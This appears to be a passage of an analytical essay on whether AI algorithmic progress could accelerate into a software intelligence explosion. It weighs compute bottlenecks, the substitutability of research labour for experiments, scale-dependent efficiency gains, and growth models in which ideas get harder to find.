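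Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a lab has enough training compute to use them. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute, but its algorithms can use only 10 well. Improving the algorithms tenfold then raises capability tenfold. Improving them another tenfold achieves nothing until the lab gets more chips. A sudden leap in research quality would therefore bring a limited gain, and further gains would require more hardware.

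Real improvements fall somewhere between this case and the usual assumption that they work equally well at every scale. Forethought uses the MIT results to calculate how much efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025. It would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. About half of the doublings would remain, mostly from switching to the Transformer.

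If the same halving applied to language models, the central estimate of r would fall from 1.9 to just below 1. This is a rough calculation, because the size of the reduction depends on the level at which training compute stops growing.

#### Davidson's correction

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence makes estimates of r too high, but thinks the bias is small for the measurements that AI companies probably use. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab discovers it when training runs use 10²² operations, and measures the gain after they have grown to 10²⁵. It records a fourfold gain, most of which it would not have got if its training runs had stayed the same size.

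The size of the bias depends on how a company measures progress. In another of Davidson's examples, a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so it records about a 3.3-fold efficiency gain.

To correct this figure, the company would train a smaller model using its 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of computing power, then work out how much computing power the 2025 methods would need to match that model. In the example, they need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5.

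Measured in doublings, the gain falls from about 1.7 to 1.3, which lowers r by about a quarter. That could matter, since it would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. But the numbers are invented, and Davidson thinks companies probably compare their methods every few months, when training runs haven't grown much. If this company made the comparison every three months, the overstatement would shrink to about a quarter of its size, because each improvement would be measured before scale had added much to its value. Later comparisons would include the improvement in both the old and new methods, so they wouldn't count the value that scale added to it afterward.

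Davidson's argument is convincing for frequent comparisons with recent methods, if companies make them. It doesn't apply to the public estimates that cover a decade or more, which include the growing value of old improvements. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

#### Whether researchers would have found the improvements

Retraining new methods at the old scale shows how well they work at that scale, but not whether researchers would have discovered them without larger computers. An improvement that depends on scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a lab with little computing power might drop it. Forethought makes this point by imagining a world that had missed the Transformer. Even a badly built Transformer would stand out there in 2026, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times.

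Davidson has argued elsewhere that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world now does fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson agrees this is a fair point but replies that the experiments leading labs now call small use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Few researchers had that much computing power a few years ago.

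If small experiments have to keep growing to reveal the next improvement, freezing computing power would slow discovery more than Davidson's correction suggests. According to Forethought, though, progress could also be faster than the past rate at a fixed scale implies. If training runs grew to 10³² operations and then stopped, researchers might still have many improvements to find that were worthless at smaller scales.

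### Why hardware and difficulty are hard to separate

The number of researchers, the computing power for experiments and the computing power for training have all grown together. A lab's efficiency gains could therefore be credited to extra staff, extra experiments, or older discoveries whose benefits depend on scale. All three explanations could fit the record perfectly, and more years of the same growth wouldn't help to choose between them.

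The inputs probably grow together because the same investment pays for them all, as Whitfill and colleagues note. This explanation is close to the common-cause answer to Hanson's puzzle.

The scale route is easier to test, because researchers can train old and new designs at several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Testing the experiment route requires something like the randomly chosen computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill suggested.

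Even if hardware drives algorithmic progress, ideas could still be getting harder to find. The model that Whitfill and colleagues use allows for both. If β were zero, meaning that ideas weren't getting harder to find, an exponential rise in experiments would have made efficiency grow faster every year. Steady growth in efficiency while computing power rises rapidly therefore requires a positive β. In this model, additional hardware has kept progress going but hasn't accelerated it because ideas have become harder to find.

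This undermines step 2. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress would slow both because hardware had stalled and because new ideas were getting harder to find, so it would make little sense to blame only one of them.

The scale route has a different implication for step 3. If two changes account for 13 of the 14 doublings since 2017, researchers found few other large efficiency gains in that period, even though their numbers and budgets grew enormously. That suggests low research productivity, at least in the part of training that the MIT experiments cover. It doesn't show that productivity was falling, because large discoveries may always have been rare.

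### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

The explanations make different predictions about a slowdown in hardware. The forecast that Whitfill and colleagues made for METR's time horizon rests on three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens it by about 0.45%.
2. Algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as the computing power used for experiments.
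3. Computing power for experiments and for training grow at the same rate.

It follows that

growth of the time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + r) × growth of computing power.

With r at 0.95, a lab that quadruples its computing power every year doubles its time horizon about every 7 months. Slightly more than half of that growth comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest comes from the better algorithms that more experiments make possible. If computing power grows half as fast, both parts of the growth halve.

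The calculation changes if something other than growth in computing power drives algorithmic progress. The table shows three cases, using the same numbers. In each, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months until the lab goes from quadrupling its computing power every year to doubling it. Research staff keep growing as before.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Time for the horizon to double after the slowdown |
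|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | 13.6 months |
| Half researchers, half the growing scale of training runs | 10.9 months |
| Researchers alone | 9.1 months |

Even if researchers alone drive algorithmic progress, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about a quarter, because training compute grows more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues also try a version with both human researchers and computing power as inputs, based on estimates for OpenAI. In this version, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, slightly less than the 50% in the main model. The version assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing experiments, an assumption that would need separate evidence.

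#### How well the forecast holds up

To test step 1, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the models in each family use the same methods. The time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, and one slope fitted both families well. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the largest models gained a little less than the slope predicted.

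If gains taper off in larger models, a hardware slowdown causes longer delays. In the main forecast, AI systems that can complete week-long tasks arrive two years later because of the slowdown. In a version that allows for tapering, they arrive seven years later.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the time horizon grew at a constant rate between 2019 and 2025. METR has since estimated a much shorter doubling time for the period after 2024 than for the whole series. If growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power, computing power must have started growing much faster too. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests something other than hardware contributed.

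*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some critics disagree. They argue that spending on computing power drives Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Both claims could be true. Fast growth in spending can explain why capabilities keep rising quickly, but it explains an acceleration only if spending has started growing faster than before, or if the company is using more of it for experiments.

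The recent acceleration makes the proportional model less reliable for forecasting, but it doesn't show that a hardware slowdown would be harmless. Better data, reasoning methods or AI assistance could have sped up progress while computing power was still growing, and labs might not be able to sustain those gains if that growth stopped.

#### Caps on large training runs

A general chip shortage would restrict both experiments and training runs, so it wouldn't show which matters more for algorithms. A legal cap on the largest training runs could show this if labs could still run unlimited smaller experiments. Forethought discusses a proposal for an international limit of 10²⁴ operations, based on the assumption that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one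 trained with today's methods and 243 times as much computing power. This is why the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms.

If half of the doublings in efficiency depend on ever larger training runs, the same five years would bring only about a 16-fold gain. The cap would then work much better than its proposers expected, and there would be less need to restrict research. If progress depends mainly on experiments that fit under the cap, labs could keep most of the 243-fold gain by running more of them.

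## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power

A lab that can't get more chips can hire more researchers or, eventually, use AI systems as researchers. This extra labour can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas only if it can replace some of the experiments the lab lacks the chips to run.

### The substitution formula

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the **elasticity of substitution**, σ. A standard formula for combining two inputs assumes that σ is the same whatever the mix:

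research effort = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both measured relative to today's levels, so research effort today is 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, represents how much computing power matters in today's mix of the two.

If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for research to continue without chips. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α). Research then needs some of both inputs, but enough extra labour can still raise effort to any level. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps total research effort.

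The table shows research effort when labour grows, computing power stays fixed and the two have equal weight.

| Labour | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no cap | no cap |

The 5.7 comes from holding K at 1 and letting L grow. Because ρ is −0.4, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the computing term. Research effort therefore approaches 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

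The cap also depends on the weight of computing power. It falls to 2.8 if that weight is two-thirds and rises to about 16 if it is one-third. Duplicated work would further lower the cap on the pace of progress. With λ at 0.75, 5.7 times the effort makes progress only 3.7 times as fast.

Labour can be a poor replacement for chips even without a cap. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of about two-thirds. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26%, so the returns to extra labour are a third of the usual estimates of r. This adjustment brings all their central estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which was originally 1.9.

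### Estimates from manufacturing

The σ of about 0.7 comes from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated how easily labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites the study and argues that a σ of 0.7 would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold, though Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

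Tom Davidson examines this argument in his 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. The 5.7-fold cap, which he rounds to 6, comes from his attempt to reconstruct Epoch AI's reasoning. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

Davidson gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply to AI research. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI researchers could multiply research labour by thousands. Under the formula, doubling labour raises output by 38% if σ is 0.71 and by 41% if σ is 1. Over that range, output would look almost the same whether or not it had a cap.

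The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites a hypothesis from Charles Jones that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers with their existing equipment, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the higher long-run estimates could apply to them almost immediately, though changes that needed slow experiments would take longer.

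Factory data also show what happens when a firm adds workers, but not what happens when its workers become much cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where everyone is as good as its median employee with one where everyone is as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would progress six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the quality of researchers matters a great deal.

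Epoch AI has another argument for a low σ. Software libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding it up, which suggests that other tasks limit the pace of research. This argument looks weaker after METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mainly because of AI assistance. But a doubling is well below a 5.7-fold cap, so it doesn't show that σ is high.

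### Evidence from AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from AI labs' choices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how the labs' computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

Suppose computing power becomes four times cheaper relative to wages. A lab that minimises its costs will use twice as much per employee if σ is 0.5, four times as much if σ is 1, and sixteen times as much if σ is 2. Computing power's share of the research budget falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

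This method gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If that is right, labour can easily replace computing power and there is no cap.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. As those runs grow, each experiment needs more computing power. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.42). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

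The two results differ because computing power became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing power falls tenfold and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment that stays at 1% of the size of the largest run now costs ten times as much. If labs meanwhile spend a growing share of their budgets on computing power, there are two ways to read this:

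- If raw computing power is what matters, labs are spending more on something that has become cheaper, so they must be using it to replace labour.
- If near-frontier experiments are what matter, labs are spending more on something that has become dearer, so they must be unable to replace it with labour.

#### How reliable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research. They assumed that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Fixing the ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong.

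The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the near-frontier calculation. Whitfill and Wu use training compute as one of the variables to explain computing power per employee, which they had calculated from that same compute. Relative prices can then explain little except differences in the number of employees. The near-zero σ may therefore reflect how they built the data more than how research works.

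The high estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 implies a cap, though a high one (around 300-fold with equal weights). The standard error is about 0.1, so σ could also be 1, which would mean no cap.

Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the wages, and their staff numbers include people who don't do research. They point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. That counts against the high estimate, though less than it would if the near-frontier data were better. Neither estimate is good enough to use in a forecast, but comparing them shows that whether labour can make up for scarce computing power depends heavily on whether researchers need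 experiments near the size of the largest training runs.

### Why a capped pace would slow down

In Davidson's imagined exchange, the advocate of a software intelligence explosion says that progress could still be very fast even if its pace is capped, and the sceptic answers that the pace will fall as ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency every year, and unlimited labour then raises its research effort to the cap of 5.7 times the current level. The next doubling takes about two months. If β is 0.48, as Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last while effort stays constant. The sixth then takes 11 months and the seventh almost 16.

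In just under three years, the lab has improved its efficiency 64-fold, or by six doublings, compared with about sevenfold at its old pace. The advocate is therefore right that a capped pace can bring a lot of progress. But progress is now slower than it was before the extra researchers arrived, so the sceptic is also right that the rapid progress won't last.

This slowdown happens only if ideas get harder to find and labour can't replace computing power, the two explanations that step 2 of the original argument tries to separate. If ideas didn't get harder to find, the lab would keep progressing 5.7 times as fast on the same chips. The lab could also keep adding researchers to offset the growing difficulty if labour could replace computing power.

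### Getting more from the same chips

The calculation assumes that a fixed stock of chips always supports the same amount of experimental work. Davidson thinks researchers could get much more work out of the same chips.

Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate the results to larger models. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't change σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, if the ratio of experiment size to model size is fixed. The gain happens only once, unless researchers keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

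Davidson's point that progress hasn't slowed despite fewer training runs at the largest scale is less persuasive when applied to individual labs. If a lab's largest training run and its experiment budget both grow a hundredfold, it can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if the rest of the world runs fewer.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. With abundant labour, a lab could analyse every idea thoroughly before testing it, design more informative tests and stop unpromising runs early. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, perfect selection would make each experiment twenty times as productive. The gain from better selection is also limited, but the limit is higher than 5.7. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory has no obvious way to make similar savings, which is another reason to be wary of the manufacturing estimates.

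The most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the formula, K doubles although the lab has no new chips, and the cap on effort rises from 5.7 to 11.3. The cap keeps rising as efficiency improves, so the pace falls only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the cap.

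This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. If the lab uses its better algorithms to train more capable models with the same computing power, near-frontier experiments take as much computing power as before. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their near-frontier version, so gains in efficiency cancel out. Epoch AI similarly warns that progress elsewhere in software may not greatly reduce the computing power needed for the necessary experiments.

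Some improvements may need few large experiments. Davidson suggests better ways of using finished models, and Chan and colleagues mention shifting research towards approaches that rely less on computing power. A lab can concentrate on whichever approach makes the best use of abundant labour, so it doesn't need every approach to work without more chips. However, that approach might run into diminishing returns sooner than the others.

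Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the cap on effort would be at least 32-fold. This estimate relies heavily on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold is somewhat implausible. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

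He also thinks the exact value of ρ within his range matters little in the early stages. That is true for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises effort 2.8-fold at one end of the range and 3.2-fold at the other. A thousandfold increase raises effort 10-fold and 32-fold respectively, a large difference when forecasting the speed of progress.

### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to explore how much extra labour could achieve. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, supplied by Nvidia H100 chips, but very different amounts of labour.

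| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | typical of a leading lab | a leading lab's usual mix | like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI lab in the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents the same lab after AI systems have taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which the AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people.

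Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing so much labour makes a company at least ten times less productive, gaining even more labour should make it at least ten times more productive, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why extra labour would stop helping much at about the level of today's labs.

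He tries to make the comparison fair. AutomatedCorp's staff is 50 times the size of NormalCorp's, while SlowCorp's is smaller than NormalCorp's by a factor of only five, partly to allow for duplicated work in a huge workforce. He also asks readers to ignore practical problems such as training runs that can't finish in a week. If a week seems too short because people need time to get started, he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks.

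#### What the formula predicts

The substitution formula doesn't support this symmetry. Counting only researcher-years, SlowCorp has 260 times less labour than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With equal weights and no adjustment for talent or duplication, the predictions are:

| σ | SlowCorp's research effort | AutomatedCorp's research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | about 60 times less than NormalCorp's | 5 times more |
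| 1 | 16 times less | 50 times more |
| 2 | 3.5 times less | 650 times more |

When labour is a poor replacement for computing power, a shortage of either limits what a company can do with the other, so the worse SlowCorp does, the less AutomatedCorp gains. Someone who believes σ is 0.71 can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only five times as productive.

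Greenblatt considers a version of this objection that compares AI labs to a farm. With a hundred times less water, a farmer would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times more water wouldn't help much without more land. He doubts that AI labs are at such a balance point, because the computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012. If labour and computing power were poor substitutes, such a lopsided increase should have left one of them nearly useless.

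The formula supports him if raw computing power is the right measure. Suppose the two inputs started out equally important, with a σ of 0.71, and computing power then grew 100,000 times as much as labour. Cost-minimising labs would now spend only about 1% of their research budgets on computing power. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's actual share at about two-thirds.

But one reader objected in a comment on the essay that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which haven't multiplied in the same way because the largest training runs have grown too. The reader doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led researchers to reasoning models or tool use. Models that small may not be capable enough to show whether such methods work.

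Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller frontier training run, of about 10²⁵ operations instead of a thousand times more, and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice gains worth a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a company progressing 20 times as fast could make up in under three months. The plan depends on whether researchers can sustain that pace with methods they can discover and test at 10²⁵ operations.

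## What limit on growth remains if ideas get harder to find

The reply in steps 5 and 6 accepts that ideas get harder to find, but says this only moves the limit on AI progress, because research effort can't grow forever either. Whether that is right depends on what "bounded" means. It could refer to any of these:

- A **ceiling** is a level the technology can never exceed.
- A **sustainable growth rate** is the fastest growth that a given rate of increase in research effort can support indefinitely. Growth may be faster for a while, but it then falls back.
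- **Fading growth** is a growth rate that falls towards zero while the level keeps rising without end.

A savings account that gains £100 every year is an example of fading growth. Its percentage gain shrinks towards zero, but the balance eventually passes any sum you name.

Under the law of motion, rising difficulty alone can make growth fade, but it doesn't put a ceiling on progress. People easily confuse the two. Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, which disputes that difficulty is rising, describes a popular story in which good ideas run low and, at the extreme, progress ends altogether.

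Suppose for now that people do all the research, so better algorithms don't add to research effort as they would if AI systems did the work.

### If research effort stays constant

Measure efficiency as a multiple of today's level, so that A starts at 1, and call the starting growth rate g₀. If research effort never changes, the law of motion becomes

growth rate = g₀ · A^(−β).

For any β above zero, this means that A^β rises in a straight line, by β · g₀ every year. After t years, therefore,

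A = (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β), and the growth rate is g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t).

Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is initially growing fast enough to triple in a year, so g₀ is about 1.10 as a continuously compounded rate. After five years, efficiency has risen to 1 + 1.10 × 5, or about 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling every year. By then, growth has slowed to about 18% a year.

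The table gives the results for other values of β, with the same starting pace.

| β | Efficiency after 5 years | Yearly growth by then | Efficiency after 50 years | Yearly growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243× | 200% | 7 × 10²³ | 200% |
| 0.2 | 41× | 69% | about 250,000× | 10% |
| 1 | 6.5× | 18% | 56× | 2% |
| 3 | 2.6× | 6.5% | 5.5× | 0.7% |

Efficiency keeps rising in every row, so increasing difficulty alone does not cap it. Even if good designs are so rare that β itself keeps rising, as in the thin-tailed example, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about one more point of quality.

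Even without a ceiling, growth can slow so much that, over the next few decades, it is hard to tell from growth that stops. A lab that triples its efficiency every year reaches a thousandfold gain in just over six years. If progress starts at that rate but effort stays constant, the same gain takes about 900 years with a β of 1 and about 300 million years with a β of 3.

The growth rate halves after 1/(β · g₀) years, which is 11 months if β is 1 and four and a half years if β is 0.2. Fast-moving fields slow down sooner because they use up their easier ideas faster.

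### If research effort keeps growing

Now suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n. As in the estimates of r, growth is steady when extra effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which happens at a rate of λn/β. If the technology is growing faster than this, difficulty wins and growth slows. If it is growing more slowly, effort wins and growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles at

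sustainable growth rate = λn/β = r × n.

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives the same result for a whole economy. He also calculates how long an economy takes to get there. If g* is the sustainable rate, the growth rate falls halfway from g₀ to g* in

(1 / (β · g*)) · ln(1 + g*/g₀) years.

Growth can stay above its sustainable rate for a very long time when ideas get harder to find slowly. The parameter β measures how quickly they get harder to find. If an economy's technology is growing at 2% a year but can sustain only 1%, its growth rate takes about 14 years to fall to 1.5% when β is 3, and about 200 years when β is 0.2.

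AI research would adjust much faster because its technology changes quickly. Suppose a lab has been tripling both its research effort and its efficiency every year, with λ and β both equal to 1. It then cuts the growth of its effort to 10% a year. Efficiency growth eventually falls to 10% a year too, getting halfway there in about ten months. After five years, efficiency is still growing at about 25% a year, compared with 18% if the lab had held its effort constant.

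By these formulas, efficiency would grow far more slowly if AI research were not expanding so rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. If effort in AI could grow only that fast, sustained efficiency growth would be about 4% a year with an r of 0.83, the chess estimate, and a little under 10% with an r of 1.9, the central estimate for language models. Efficiency would then double every 7 to 17 years, compared with under eight months at today's threefold yearly gain.

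### If research effort shrinks

Research effort can also fall, and then the technology does have a ceiling. Jones considers this case because birth rates in many countries are already too low to keep their populations from declining in the long run. If effort shrinks at a rate η, technology approaches the level

A* = (1 + β · g₀ / (λη))^(1/β).

This is the constant-effort formula with 1/(λη) in place of the number of years. If λ is 1 and effort shrinks by 5% a year, continuously compounded, all future research adds up to 20 years' worth at today's level. If β is also 1 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, efficiency can never rise more than 23-fold. As the rate of decline in effort approaches zero, this ceiling rises without limit.

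The decline in research effort would create a ceiling even if ideas never got harder to find. With β at zero, 20 years' worth of research gives a total of 20 triplings, or about a 3.5-billion-fold gain. Rising difficulty makes the ceiling far lower.

### Crawford's case against stagnation

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that stagnation is not inevitable even if ideas get harder to find. He accepts that a constant amount of research can't sustain exponential growth. But he points out that Charles Jones built his model to explain steady growth, not a slowdown. As ideas get harder to find, people devote more researchers and better tools to finding them.

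His main evidence is that growth has sped up over the long run. If rising difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest in the Stone Age, when nearly all the easy ideas were still available.

An earlier version of his essay, *Draft for comment*, quotes the economist Samuel Kortum on why researchers keep increasing their efforts. If inventions become more valuable over time, it is worth spending more to find each one. By the same reasoning, an AI lab will pay twice as much for the next doubling of efficiency as it did for the last if it expects to earn at least twice as much from it.

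Crawford also compares ideas with minerals. A mine can run out, but prospectors find new deposits and learn to use poorer ores. Similarly, one line of research can be exhausted while new fields open up. Something similar happened in AI when the gains from pretraining disappointed and reinforcement learning provided new ones. The comparison explains why past predictions of exhaustion failed, but the next field may not open up in time.

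He also pictures knowledge as an expanding sphere. Each researcher can push out only a fixed patch of the surface, so a larger sphere needs more researchers to keep the whole surface moving at the same speed. With a constant number of researchers, the sphere gains the same volume every year, so β is 1 if we measure knowledge by volume. If we measure it by radius, β is 3, because each extra metre of radius takes more volume than the last. By either measure, the sphere keeps growing forever.

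Holden Karnofsky is more pessimistic. In Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, he expects further stagnation in scientific output by default, and lists population growth among the most likely ways to avoid it. Both writers think progress depends on whether effort grows fast enough to offset rising difficulty, and they differ mainly over how much effort there will be. Past growth in effort can't settle that question, because it depended on conditions that may not last.

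### Where more research effort would come from

Jones divides the sources of US economic growth into those that can continue indefinitely and those that can't. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. By his rough estimate, rising education contributed 0.5 percentage points of this, a growing share of people in research 0.7, better use of talent and other resources 0.3, and a larger share of the population in work 0.2. The remaining 0.3 points came from population growth.

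Every source of growth except population growth must eventually level off. Lifespan limits how long people can spend in school, and the share of people who work as researchers can't exceed 100%. In Jones's model, a one-off improvement in any of these sources raises the level of income permanently but the growth rate only temporarily. Once they stop improving, only the 0.3 percentage points from population growth remain.

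Jones considers whether growth could continue forever if researchers kept getting better instead of more numerous. If each year of education makes a researcher about 5% more productive, 20 years of education raises productivity by a fixed amount, and the next generation starts again from zero. Endless growth from better researchers would require people whose parents were twice as skilled to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence for that.

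Growth in research effort may already be slowing. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, and by 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth slowed from 4.1% to 2.8%. When Jones added China and Russia, growth hardly slowed, but it is unclear how much Chinese research was catching up with existing technology instead of advancing it.

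If the world's population and the share of people doing research both level off, growth fades towards zero. Crawford accepts this and calls the result a plateau, but in the model technology keeps improving, only more and more slowly. With a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, technology takes about 230 years to double and about another 1,900 to double again.

#### Room for expansion in AI research

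But the number of researchers can still grow a lot before it reaches its limit. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. He suggests that economic development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply the number by three or even seven.

A single field has even more room to grow, because it can recruit from all the others. Suppose 10,000 people now work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI systems, and their number doubles every year. In ten years there would be 10 million, as many as all the researchers in the world today, and in twenty years they would outnumber humanity. The current pace of expansion can't last for decades, but it could last long enough to affect most forecasts.

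Expanding from 10,000 researchers to 10 million would also eventually raise the level of efficiency to 1,000^r times what it would otherwise have been. That is about 300 times if r is 0.83, and 1,000 times if r is 1. This assumes that the new recruits are as good as the old ones and have the chips they need.

By Jones's accounting, temporary sources have provided more than 80% of US growth for over half a century, so "temporary" growth can matter more to a forecaster than the sustainable rate.

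### Ceilings in principle

The law of motion allows a technology to reach any level if researchers work on it long enough, but real technologies may have ceilings that the equation leaves out. Jones mentions that there may be a best possible idea.

For some problems, computer scientists can prove a limit on how much algorithms can improve. One example is finding the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest total in a list that includes negative numbers. A list of a million numbers contains about 500 billion stretches, but Kadane's algorithm finds the largest total by reading the list once. No correct method can skip a number, because the skipped number might change the answer. According to *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), a survey of progress in algorithms' use of memory, this 1982 method is still the single optimal algorithm for the problem.

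*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that around half of the problems in one collection of standard problems already have asymptotically optimal algorithms. An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if no other algorithm's running time grows more slowly as the problem gets larger, ignoring constant factors.

*A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) suggests that improvements in algorithms may have become less common since the 1970s because many problems already have provably optimal algorithms. In data on effort and progress, this would look just like ideas getting harder to find, although extra effort can overcome rising difficulty but can't improve on a proven optimum.

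#### Why proven limits say little about AI

An asymptotically optimal algorithm can still become much faster. If one method takes 1,000 steps for each item and another takes 10, both running times grow in proportion to the number of items, but the second method is a hundred times as fast. An AI lab would count that speedup as enormous algorithmic progress.

*An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* describes a general method that is nearly optimal in theory but usually impractical. For any precisely defined problem, it is asymptotically only five times slower than the fastest algorithm that can be proved correct. But it first has to search through possible programs and proofs, which adds a fixed amount of time that is usually far too long for practical use.

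Accepting a slightly worse answer can also get around a limit. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every stop on a map. Finding the shortest route for one map with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. Li and colleagues report that an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

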